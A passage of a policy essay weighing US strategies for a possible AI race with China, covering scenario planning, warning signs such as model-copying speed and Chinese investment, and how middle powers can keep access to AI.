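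The US government can act very fast. In June 2026, it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two best models, including access for the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic disabled the models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. A government that can act this quickly but has no plan may do serious harm to its own companies and allies. This supports Sullivan and Feldman's call for plans that are ready to carry out, although a plan written for one of their eight possible worlds may not fit the crisis that arrives.

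The most serious objection is that preparing for a race can start one. Drexler warns that what one state considers a reasonable hedge may look like aggression to another. Some critics think this has already happened. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that the idea of a race may misrepresent China's priorities, and that companies have used it to argue for looser regulation and military partnerships. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays published in June 2026 by the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, challenges the same idea.

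Suppose China has a 40% chance of racing if the United States doesn't launch a crash programme and an 80% chance if it does. The programme would then double the chance of the race it was meant to win. A planner who tests the programme only in World One would miss this effect, because the grid takes China's behaviour as given. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that American decisions affect which world comes about, but their method has no step for estimating how much.

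Governments could favour preparations that don't threaten other countries, such as better security for hospitals. A plan to sabotage China's data centres, by contrast, gives China a reason to race. CNAS recommends measures of both kinds. It proposes talks with China about AGI, but also an exercise on how the United States might stop China from developing it, and preparations to steal the technology if China develops it first. A government could do all three, but a leak about the last two would make the talks harder.

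### Signposts in 2026

Sullivan and Feldman suggest watching three signals: the pace of progress at the frontier, how quickly rivals reproduce new capabilities, and changes in Chinese investment. The first two have clearly changed, but Sullivan and Feldman don't set thresholds, so there is no strict test of whether the signals have been met.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed makes superintelligence more likely than it seemed when these strategies were proposed. But in a narrower test, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, and success would be an early warning that AI might soon improve itself. The test is useful because it covers the messy work that most benchmarks leave out.

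The evidence suggests that AI models themselves, at least, are easy to copy. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which anyone would soon be able to download. *FP! Week In Review #41*, a newsletter, judged it about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 or somewhat better. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out in June. China was therefore roughly one generation behind, although having a good model doesn't mean having enough chips to run it for millions of users.

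A delay of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, a rival six months behind has a horizon a little over half as long as the leader's. If they double every 3.6 months, the rival's horizon is less than a third as long. The first two questions therefore can't be answered separately, because a delay that counts as easy copying when progress is slow could count as hard copying when it is fast.

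Evidence about China's intentions is the most mixed. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but isn't the central goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Horowitz and Kahn note that China's AI Plus programme aims for wide use across industries by 2027. Kimi K3 doesn't settle the question because, according to Sullivan and Feldman, China might occasionally produce a large model even if it weren't racing. They say the scale of its training runs would be a better sign than any single release. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

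The other strategies are harder to check. Drexler expects mounting pressure to force a change of course but doesn't name an event that would show it was time to change. Lonergan and Jensen would reconsider if an AI-powered China threatened the American homeland, but by then it might be too late to respond. CNAS recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds, which would give more warning.

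### Countries that can't join the race

Most governments have no realistic chance of building the most capable AI. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that no country except the United States or China can secure every part of the AI supply chain for itself. Other countries have to choose whom to depend on and how. They can still get AI that is good enough for most purposes without developing frontier models, as long as freely available models keep catching up with the frontier within months.

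Segal warns that relying on this is dangerous because, if AI starts to improve itself and each new model needs vast amounts of energy and computing power, the gap could widen until middle powers can never close it. The most important indicator for them is therefore how far freely available models lag behind the best ones, rather than which superpower is ahead.

The June cut-off also showed how quickly a foreign government can take away access to AI. A country that keeps a downloadable model on its own computers has a backup that nobody can switch off remotely. At present that model may well be Chinese, which brings other risks. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) reported in September that Washington was still deciding how to regulate such models. Running the backup also requires chips, which a small country would have to buy before the next crisis.
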